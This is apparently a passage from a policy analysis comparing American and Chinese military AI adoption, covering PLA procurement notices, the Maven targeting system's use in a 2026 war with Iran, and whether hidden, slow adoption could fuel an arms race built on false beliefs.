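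The two results differ mainly because Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose only once. A state that learns its rival is close can only cut corners or accept a greater chance of losing. In a longer race, it can also slow down and see whether the rival does the same. Openness is therefore most useful while there is still time to respond, and most dangerous near the end. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) similarly argues that full information could hasten either a final sprint to deployment or an agreement to stop.

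Doubt about the technology itself seems to encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race to build an AI far more capable than humans, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are less certain that anyone can build it, both would choose to pause under more conditions. Lower decisiveness has the same effect, because in both cases a state that cuts corners is less sure of gaining from it. Exaggerating how soon a technology will arrive could therefore make a race more dangerous even if everyone judged the rival correctly.

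Misjudging the gap could also prevent an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* examines pacts in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. When the rewards of winning are high, such pacts can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. They do not require perfect monitoring, but each side must know roughly how large the gap is to see that a deal is worth making. A leader that wrongly thought its rival had nearly caught up might refuse to share anything, even if the gap was wide enough for a pact to work.

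## What is known of China's military AI, and what does Washington believe?

Most public evidence on China's military AI concerns what its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to buy and what their researchers are studying. Much less is public about fielded capability, meaning equipment and software that operational units have and can use. American analysts can read many of the PLA's requests to suppliers but rarely learn what the suppliers delivered. They had a similar gap in the late 1950s, when they could follow Soviet missile tests but had almost no evidence of production.

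### What the PLA asks companies to build

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals, which are notices that describe a job and invite companies to bid for it. The PLA published these requests in 2023 and 2024, and the three researchers classed them as related to AI. All three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

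They selected the notices from a larger collection using keyword searches and a small OpenAI language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese text. Their report covers systems for finding targets, gathering intelligence, communicating, attacking or protecting computer networks, and helping commanders make decisions. It mostly leaves robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and computer chips to later reports.

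| Field | Examples of what the PLA asked for | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea warfare | Software that recognises submarines from sonar data; maps of ocean noise, salinity and temperature | American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones |
| Ships at sea | Systems that combine data from many sensors to track vessels | The navy would have to find enemy ships in a war over Taiwan |
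| Space | Algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit or notice changes in it | To track American satellites and perhaps attack them |
| Command | Forecasts of political events; control of more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, over more than 200 miles | The PLA has little trust in its officers' judgement |
| Influence operations | A library for making fake video and audio, with material in at least ten languages | To sway opinion abroad and at home |
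| Base security | In one notice, over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses | To detect intruders and keep watch on people at the base |

Most of the notices offered fairly small budgets, and many gave the winner only three to six months to finish. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and does not expect much from any one of them. The researchers do not know which projects produced working technology or whether the PLA adopted it.

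The notices are evidence of weakness as well as ambition. China's navy keeps asking for better ways to find submarines, presumably because it is unhappy with its current methods. The PLA is also interested in decision support systems, which gather and rank information, targets or options for a commander. Other armed forces are buying such systems too, but the PLA also hopes they will make up for shortcomings in its officer corps.

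The 9,000 figure would be a poor measure of Chinese strength. It rests on a broad definition that covers any project that may involve AI, any hardware that may support it, and the collection or labelling of data. When Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether a space or cyber project used AI, they generally included it. They also assumed that the maritime notices had a military or security purpose because the PLA had issued them, although a map of ocean temperatures is also useful to fishing fleets. In some of the space notices, the Chinese word for "target" may only mean an object to detect. These choices are sensible for a survey of what interests the PLA, and the report discloses them, but they all make the effort look larger.

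The collection also lacks classified notices, which could make the effort look smaller than it is. The PLA seems to use public notices largely to reach commercial firms that have not worked for it before, so the collection probably misses the most secret work of its traditional suppliers. Other researchers will find it hard to check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not identify individual documents, considering them sensitive.

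Although the study could not measure adoption, it draws firm conclusions for American policy. It recommends faster experimentation, reform of military purchasing and continued limits on chip exports to China. Some of this advice would make sense no matter what systems Chinese units have. But the argument that the United States should hurry because China is hurrying depends on how many of these short projects succeed, which is unknown. The study also recommends talks with Beijing about decision support systems, and continued monitoring to keep the American view of the challenge in proportion.

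### What Chinese experts see as obstacles

An earlier CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed 59 articles that PLA officers and researchers, defence industry engineers, and academics published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022. These writers believed AI gave China a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily, but many feared that the PLA was still behind in both developing and fielding AI.

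The writers named many obstacles. They said the PLA had trouble collecting, managing and analysing its own data, needed better high-end sensors, and had technical standards and testing that were too weak. They also doubted that it could protect its networks, keep communications working in a major war, or build AI that commanders could trust. The American military seems to face some of the same problems. Many of the writers worried that unreliable systems might fire on their own side, kill civilians, or start or widen a war.

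These articles are useful because the writers knew the PLA better than most foreigners do and were writing for Chinese readers. But they are not neutral. A researcher who wants money for better sensors has a reason to call the existing ones inadequate, much as the US Air Force had a reason to believe in a large Soviet bomber fleet. The latest articles also date from 2022, which is old by the standards of AI.

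The journals are most useful as a baseline for the later notices. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA was asking companies for ways to combine data from different sensors, protect networks and keep drones in contact with one another. These needs were close to problems the journals had described, so the PLA was trying to fix known weaknesses, but the notices don't show how much progress it had made. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that open Chinese research was "frank" that the country could not currently close the overall gap with the United States in military AI.

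### Demonstrations and signs of use

In January 2026 an institution under the PLA tested drone swarms that used AI, and Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones at once. This is good evidence that Chinese engineers can make a large swarm work under conditions they choose. It does not show how the swarm would perform against an enemy jamming its signals, how many such swarms the PLA has, or whether ordinary units train with them. Western observers at the 1955 air display in Moscow also saw real bombers, but they overestimated how many more the Soviet Union had.

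The Chinese frigate Qinzhou is closer to an example of fielded capability. In March 2026 an official military website announced that the navy was giving the ship an algorithm to reveal blind spots in its air defences. The website cited state media and experts who placed the frigate among the most advanced in service. Defense News treats this as one of many similar announcements, and mentions an article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, on the use of AI in battlefield perception, decision support and autonomous control. A named warship is better evidence than a general claim, but it is only one ship, and the praise for it comes from the Chinese government.

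Some of the AI the PLA has begun to use has little to do with fighting. An analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its medical services, according to the national security news site The Cipher Brief. A count of PLA organisations using AI would include these medical services along with any unit that used it to choose targets.

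Research papers are better evidence of methods than of use. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents showing that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence work. This suggests that the researchers found the American models worth learning from. It also means that the PLA can share in part of any American lead in models, because researchers can copy some of a model's abilities without having the model itself.

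### Where China is strong

Yi judged military AI as a whole, and China may be ahead in parts of it. An analyst in Taiwan told Defense News that China might have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. The claim is plausible because swarms suit a country with the world's largest manufacturing industry. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, concluded in its annual threat assessment that future wars will require a balance of quality and quantity. Expensive weapons take too long to replace in a long and intense war, and some armies have made up for simple weapons by producing huge numbers of them.

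The PLA's short contracts are another advantage if it uses them well. A buyer that gets a prototype in six months can drop a bad idea before spending much on it, then try a better one. Probasco and colleagues compare this with the rapid improvement of weapons in Ukraine. They also found that many notices limit this advantage by accepting bids only from companies that have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest firms. The rule has exceptions or ways around it, because the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023.

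There is evidence against both parts of The Cipher Brief's stronger claim, that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" while the United States would first have to pass a law. The PLA was advertising for suppliers and often turning away young companies, which suggests it could not command the industry instantly. The same article describes a $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic from July 2025, so at least one American technology company was already working for the military.

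### Computing power, models and fielded systems

A claim that one country is "ahead in AI" can refer to its computing power, its best models or the AI its armed forces can use, and the evidence for each is different.

The American lead is clearest in computing power, which depends on advanced chips. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that limits on high-end processors had held back China's AI industry, but that smugglers had probably supplied American chips to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Cipher Brief reported in 2026 that none of the chips had arrived, because Beijing was steering its large technology companies towards Chinese chipmakers.

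None of this measures each country's total computing power, or how much of China's the PLA can use. Some military tasks, such as recognising a ship in a satellite photograph, take far less computing than training a leading language model. Others are more demanding, and the PLA's plans to map and predict undersea conditions were large enough to need their own requests for storage and computing. The PLA's notices also show that it wanted chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so the shortage probably affects it directly.

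The best Chinese models seem to be only months behind the best American ones. According to The Cipher Brief, some assessments put Chinese open models three to six months behind the leading American models, and broader estimates from the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an interviewer called two new Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, very impressive. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

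This evidence includes no comparable figure for fielded systems, and a lead in models is a poor substitute for one. The Cipher Brief points out that armed forces need years to absorb a new technology, which makes a lead of a few months almost meaningless. Suppose a Chinese company matches an American model after seven months. If American forces take three years to put such a model into service and Chinese forces take two, Chinese units will have it five months before American ones. If those times are reversed, American units will have it 19 months earlier. These delays are invented, but a one-year difference in either direction is longer than the whole gap in models.

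Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to existing command systems. Outsiders find these things hardest to observe. The Chinese journals of 2020–22 listed data and testing among the PLA's main problems, which is a reason to doubt that the PLA would deploy AI faster in every field.

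### What American officials say

Senior American officials mostly say the United States is ahead. In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence referred to America's "leading position" in AI innovation, including advanced chip design. It called China the most capable competitor and said China aimed to become the global leader by 2030.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was more emphatic at a defence forum in 2025. "We're ahead in AI for a lot of reasons," he said, according to the transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*. His reasons were that the four leading companies were all American and that the United States had the most advanced chips. He also said Chinese companies had built some of their open models by learning from American ones.

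During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to hold serious talks about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the same talks would happen if China were that far ahead.

These claims are mostly about chips and models, and they agree fairly well with the evidence on both. They establish less about the armed forces. The threat assessment describes China "driving AI adoption at scale" and lists talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. That passage refers to the country as a whole, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about the PLA.

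Michael worried that China could catch up because its government can order the whole country to pursue a priority, combine its data faster and put more people to work on research. He also hoped that Huawei's chips would not catch up with Nvidia's too quickly. He concluded that local rules must not slow American AI companies down. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor on the same panel, said that the United States would not beat China if it blocked everything with regulation. People can therefore argue for speeding up whether they think the United States is far ahead, slightly ahead or behind.

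Another panel member, Horacio Rozanski, who heads the consulting firm Booz Allen, separated three questions more clearly than most officials do: which country has the best technology, whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and who uses AI most effectively for national security. He thought the United States led on the first and China was "going all in" on the second. He answered the third by saying that China was more reckless, which does not show how effective its systems are.

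The Department of Defense's annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out that December. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the report stated that Beijing had been catching up with the United States in generative AI. Deseret News (2026) quotes a line saying that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including AI.

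The Pentagon's statements about China can all be true even if the PLA is not close to the United States in the AI its units can use. Words such as "catching up" and "accelerate" describe how fast China is progressing without indicating how far behind it remains, and the 2030 target is an intention. The bomber gap forecasts also relied heavily on a supposed Soviet intention.

Chinese documents support one American claim about China's intentions. The 2025 US threat assessment judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The PLA's requests for deepfake systems fit this judgment well. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the 2026 assessment dropped disinformation altogether. Official emphasis can therefore change for reasons unrelated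 to what the rival is doing.

### The warning about another missile gap

Some Americans have made much more alarming claims. In October 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China, according to a *Financial Times* headline cited in CSET's report on Chinese journals. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) listed fears of gaps in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics and artificial intelligence. It compared them with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which mocked the Cold War habit of finding a dangerous "gap" everywhere.

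Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has warned that the United States could repeat the error of the bomber and missile gaps. He was the first director of Project Maven, which brought AI into American military intelligence, and later of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*.

Most senior officials now say in public that the United States is ahead, so the parallel with the missile gap fits their expectations better than their current statements. The missile gap was also mainly a forecast. A forecast that China will lead by 2030 could go wrong in the same way if it treats the PLA's requests and television demonstrations as trained units.

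An estimate based on public evidence could also prove too low, as American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs did in the 1960s, because that evidence leaves out China's classified programmes. Officials may know more than they say, as they did about Iraq in 2002. Open sources indicate that China is behind in advanced chips, months behind in leading models and perhaps ahead in drone swarms. They do not show how many PLA units use AI in their daily work, which a forecast of military strength would have to start from.

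## What is known of American military AI, and what do Chinese analysts believe?

American forces use AI heavily to gather and sort information, and much less to control weapons. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 gave outsiders a far better view of this than they have of the PLA's AI. But most of the figures come from officials responsible for the software, and the figures measure how much the forces used it, not how much it helped.

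### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built as part of Project Maven, is the American military's main software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Anthropic's language model, Claude, lets users ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

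In exercises in 2023–24, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war.

In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a government official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. At that rate, Maven's users could have processed all 13,000 targets in under three days. The forces struck an average of about 340 a day, so after the first day the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than the software did. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July the American commander in the region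 was telling Washington that his target list "had been mostly exhausted".

Official claims about speed are hard to check. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Later in the same testimony, he said that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks, though he may have meant different steps. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes a more specific claim by the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

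The Pentagon has also published figures on use. At one point Maven was handling about 20 billion tokens a day, and peak daily use had risen about 45-fold. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the figure measures activity. When Breaking Defense asked what this activity had produced in Iran, for its article *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

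The faster strikes did not win the war, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. His criticism applies more to the strategy than to the software, which was built to find targets.

On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 people by O'Connor's count and at least 175 by Breaking Defense's. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, and some also cite too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is not clear what part Maven played. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does.

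### How many people use it

Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users. CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000, based on a report of 20,000 users in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months. The official figure suggests that the number of users grew about two and a half times in that year, rather than quadrupling.

The Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, GenAI.mil, had 1.2 million users in a department of more than three million people. Just over 30,000 of those users, or about one in forty, had received training. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI and that the quality of the resulting work was still in doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), many of the military's AI systems support ordinary staff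 work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance or matching people to jobs.

Maven is spreading further. Stanley's office says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In August the Pentagon appointed a new director to make it central to command and control, although some people who spoke to DefenseScoop questioned its early impact (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Maven now looks like a clear case of adoption at headquarters that plan air strikes, because trained staff there use it routinely in war. Such use is much stronger evidence of adoption than a count of GenAI.mil accounts.

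### What slows adoption

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, found in an August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment that American military AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools made the air strikes on Iran faster and larger without changing how the United States fights. Drones are becoming more autonomous but still depend heavily on their pilots.

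Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example. He also judges what would happen to each in an all-out war with a country such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The best object-recognition models work about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
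| Culture | The Army spent a decade pairing attack helicopters with an unsuitable drone | Would persist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucracy | A plan for thousands of drones within two years delivered hundreds | Would ease quickly |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output would rise, but key parts would stay scarce |
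| Testing | An unmanned helicopter flew within about a year, then needed six more before it was cleared for operations | Would speed up, but commanders would still insist on basic safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off installing AI software during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Would remain difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait an hour for permission to strike | Would speed up, but commanders would keep the final decision |

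Steckler supports these judgements with historical examples. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Militaries need time to absorb even proven equipment. Washington agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to use them consistently.

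Drones are one of the hardest tests the study could have used, and software such as Maven avoids several of the barriers, including the shortage of Chinese parts. The study also relies on interviews and selected cases, most of which are failures. One success is LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. A very small company won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and it was flying in combat less than a year later.

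Two of the failures show how easily a foreign analyst could overestimate American forces. From 2014 the Army experimented with teams of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could, so some units left it behind when they went to war. Yet the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

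The other is the Replicator Initiative, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 with a promise of "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It had delivered only hundreds of drones by August 2025, so a forecast based on the announcement would have been several times too high.

### Too few overseers, and a ban that did not last

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon office responsible for ensuring that military AI is safe and reliable had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.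 Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

In an earlier review, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open in September 2025. Steckler adds that in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

These shortages do not necessarily slow adoption, and may speed it up in the short run by removing checks. But they make it harder for the Pentagon to know how well its tools work, and estimating the gap with China requires a good measure of American AI too. In the 1950s, American capabilities were the easier side of the comparison to measure.

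A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made it uncertain even which AI tools the military uses. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The military nevertheless used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

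In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in their weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the National Security Agency was allowed to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, and its senior officials argued that repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model.

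Pentagon officials deny that they are slow. One said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That may well be true, but connecting a new model to a network takes much less time than teaching units when to trust it. Emil Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch to others on classified systems.

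### What Chinese experts have written

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 journal articles from 2016–20 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These experts thought the United States was ahead and tended to overestimate its military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. The paper compares their discussions to American fears of a missile gap.

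It judged the Chinese experts' beliefs against what Western open sources reported at the time. The experts may have been less wrong than they looked if the United States had secret programmes, but the Shadow and Replicator cases suggest that the error is natural, because the United States publishes its plans in detail and often takes years to admit that they have failed.

The experts worried that an American anti-ship missile with AI guidance could help overwhelm Chinese air defences, that software could automatically find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that AI support for American commanders would leave China less time to react. Many thought AI could make miscalculation more likely or weaken a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. The experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason for China to speed up its own work.

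The articles from 2020–22 in CSET's later review also describe China as behind. Sam Bresnick, who wrote the review, says in the podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024) that some of the writers thought the gap was growing. They worried about data partly because China had not fought a war in about 40 years. The PLA had to train its systems largely on data from exercises, while the United States had collected drone and satellite data through years of fighting.

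Many of these writers feared that AI could escalate a war, even to the use of nuclear weapons, according to a CSET summary of Bresnick's work. Bresnick started the project partly because Americans kept telling him, without good evidence, that China cared less than they did about the risks of AI.

### After the Iran war

Neither review covers anything published after 2022, so neither shows what Chinese experts learned from the Iran war. The war probably strengthened their worry about data, since American forces now have records of thousands more strikes. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said the campaign showed other militaries what these systems can do. An analyst in Beijing who relied on Stanley's testimony would see an enemy that finds targets in seconds, while one who read Steckler would also see too few drones and no clear victory, despite excellent targeting software.

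The war also gave China an example of how to fight such an enemy. Early in the war, Iran attacked commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates with drones and missiles. Steckler cites a report from November 2025, before the war, that China was training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and strike its data infrastructure. That training shows that the PLA takes American AI seriously, though an army might prepare the same way against an equal.

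More recent statements, such as Sophie Wushuang Yi's in 2026, still put China behind. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told reporters in an article carried by ChinaTechNews that Chinese officials "realize there is a gap in capability". He found them more interested in talks on AI than on nuclear weapons or missile defence, and some had privately begun to discuss forms of arms control. His account is closer to leaders' views than a journal article, but it is an American's description of what unnamed Chinese officials think.

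### Do the articles show what leaders think?

The articles have some advantages as evidence. Bresnick says that most of the journals he used are run by the PLA, state arms companies or universities linked to the military, so the articles express views that these institutions are at least willing to print. Most of the articles are also hard to find online, and he needed a subscription database to read them, so they are less likely to have been written to mislead foreigners.

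But China's leaders, not its officers and engineers, decide how fast it arms. They have secret intelligence, and they may discount warnings from researchers who want larger budgets. The American record from the 1950s is a reason to be cautious about inferring leaders' views from published sources. A Soviet analyst who read American magazines and Senate hearings in 1959 would have concluded that the United States thought it was falling behind, but Eisenhower doubted that it was.

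There is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese specialists believed China was behind in 2016–22. The evidence that they still believe this is weaker, and the evidence that China's leaders do is weakest. Most senior American officials say the United States is ahead. Stanley even told Congress that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding", the area in which Steckler finds the most problems. The two countries seem to agree about who leads overall, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union during the missile gap.

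They can agree on that and still misjudge the size of the lead. Bresnick recalls a claim in Washington that China was spending $100 billion a year on AI, when CSET's research suggested about $10 billion. In his testimony, Stanley compares $150–300 billion of Chinese state investment in energy and computing over recent decades with tens of billions from the American government. His comparison omits the more than $400 billion that, by his own figures, private companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

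## Does slow and hidden adoption of AI make racing on false beliefs more likely?

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. An AI system adds little to military strength until units have it and have trained with it.
2. Outsiders see much more of the work that comes before that point than of what happens after it.
3. Many projects take years to reach units, and many never do.
4. Outsiders who judge a rival by the work they can see will therefore think it stronger than it is, and the slower its adoption, the larger their error.
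5. Governments arm against the strength they think a rival has.

If all five claims are true, slow and hidden adoption makes a state more likely to race against capabilities its rival does not have. What is known of American and Chinese forces supports the claims about visibility and delay. The last two claims are less secure, because outsiders might allow for stalled projects and governments might speed up for reasons that have little to do with a rival.

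### What outsiders can see

| Stage | What outsiders can often see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public releases, test scores, research papers | Unreleased models |
| Prototype | Demonstrations, television footage | Failed trials, and how carefully the organisers arranged the successful ones |
| Contract | Requests to suppliers, awards, budgets | Whether the supplier delivered anything useful |
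| Fielded unit | An announcement about one ship or squadron | How many other units have the system, and whether they use it |
| Trained force | Large exercises, wars | Daily routine, and how far commanders trust the system |

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a headquarters looks the same from above whether or not its staff use AI to choose targets.

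The early stages are also the easiest to exaggerate. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to copy abilities nobody can achieve.

Much of the exaggeration is aimed at a domestic audience. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a study of American weapons programmes, points out that a manager whose project is competing for money has good reason not to dwell on its problems. Outsiders cannot tell the managers who mislead on purpose from those who believe what they say, so they have to take the claims at face value. For example, officials and contractors called the US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million on it over fifteen years. A foreign navy that believed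 the publicity would have prepared for a weapon that never entered service.

Genuine tests can mislead too. An experimental American program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles was trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it worked about a quarter of the time, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. Anyone who had seen it tested only on the familiar view would have thought it reliable.

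The US Air Force uses AI to predict faults in more than 3,000 aircraft, which keeps more of them ready to fly but offers little for outsiders to see. Hidden adoption like this can lead outsiders to underestimate a rival, particularly in maintenance, logistics and intelligence.

### A hundred projects on each side

Suppose two countries, A and B, each announce 100 military AI projects. A knows that 10 of its own have reached military units, but not how many of B's have. If A assumes that B faces the same delays, it infers that B also has 10 and sees no gap. If A believes that B has no bureaucracy to slow it down, it might guess that 60 of B's projects have reached units and conclude that it is 50 behind. A has the same evidence about B in both cases, so the perceived gap comes entirely from A's assumption about how B works.

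This error can be larger when A adopts AI slowly. If 50 of A's projects had reached units and A guessed 60 for B, it would perceive a gap of only 10.

Either assumption can be wrong. Americans often picture a Chinese government that can order the whole country to pursue a priority, which suggests an estimate of 60, but the obstacles that Chinese officers and engineers describe suggest a much lower number. Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that a rival works like their own country, as Americans did when they forecast a large Soviet fleet of tanker aircraft. A could also guess too low, inferring 2 when the truth is 10, if it thinks B's officers are too rigid to use AI.

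What happened to the other 90 projects also matters. If B has abandoned them, A's figure of 60 is wrong. If they are only late, 60 may be a fair forecast for a few years from now, and A's mistake is to treat it as B's present strength.

Suppose A tries to close the supposed gap by starting more projects. At its own rate of 10 per cent, it needs 600 projects to get 60 systems into service, so it announces 500 more. Even if B judges A's rate correctly, it now expects A to have 60 systems and needs 600 projects of its own to keep up. A still guesses that 60 per cent of B's projects will enter service, so it now expects B to have 360 systems. Budgets would soon stop this, but by then both countries would be reacting to a real buildup that began with A's false guess.

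A could instead try to raise its own rate from 10 per cent to 60 by removing whatever is holding up its projects. If the obstacle is duplicate paperwork, A gets 50 more useful systems cheaply, and its mistake leaves it better off. If the obstacle is a set of tests that those systems would have failed, A puts 50 faulty systems into service to catch up with a rival that has only 10 in service.

### Does delay leave time to correct the mistake?

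A false estimate does less harm if analysts correct it before anyone acts on it, and slow adoption gives them more time to do so. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, while the US Army's experiment with pairing helicopters and drones lasted more than twice as long. Public deadlines also help. The Replicator Initiative's deadline revealed its shortfall within about two years.

But time helps only if new evidence arrives, and militaries tend to announce plans faster than they produce results. Five months after the Replicator deadline passed, the Pentagon announced seven new AI projects. An analyst who judges a rival by its latest plan will keep concluding that it is about to make a large advance.

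The delay may also shrink. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, companies can in principle change software much more cheaply and quickly than tanks or aircraft, although military certification, secrecy rules and testing slow them down. Once a force has the right networks and trained users, it could receive a new model within days. An accurate estimate that a rival was adopting AI slowly could then go out of date before anyone noticed, so analysts have some reason to lean towards a higher estimate.

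### Can tests of commercial models or evidence from war settle it?

American analysts can download and test China's open models, which they could never do with a Soviet missile. A Chinese company therefore can't easily bluff about a model it has published. But the difference from the 1950s is smaller than it looks, because the missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviets had, not what those missiles could do. Similarly, analysts who test a model learn what it could do for the PLA, but they still don't know whether the PLA is using it.

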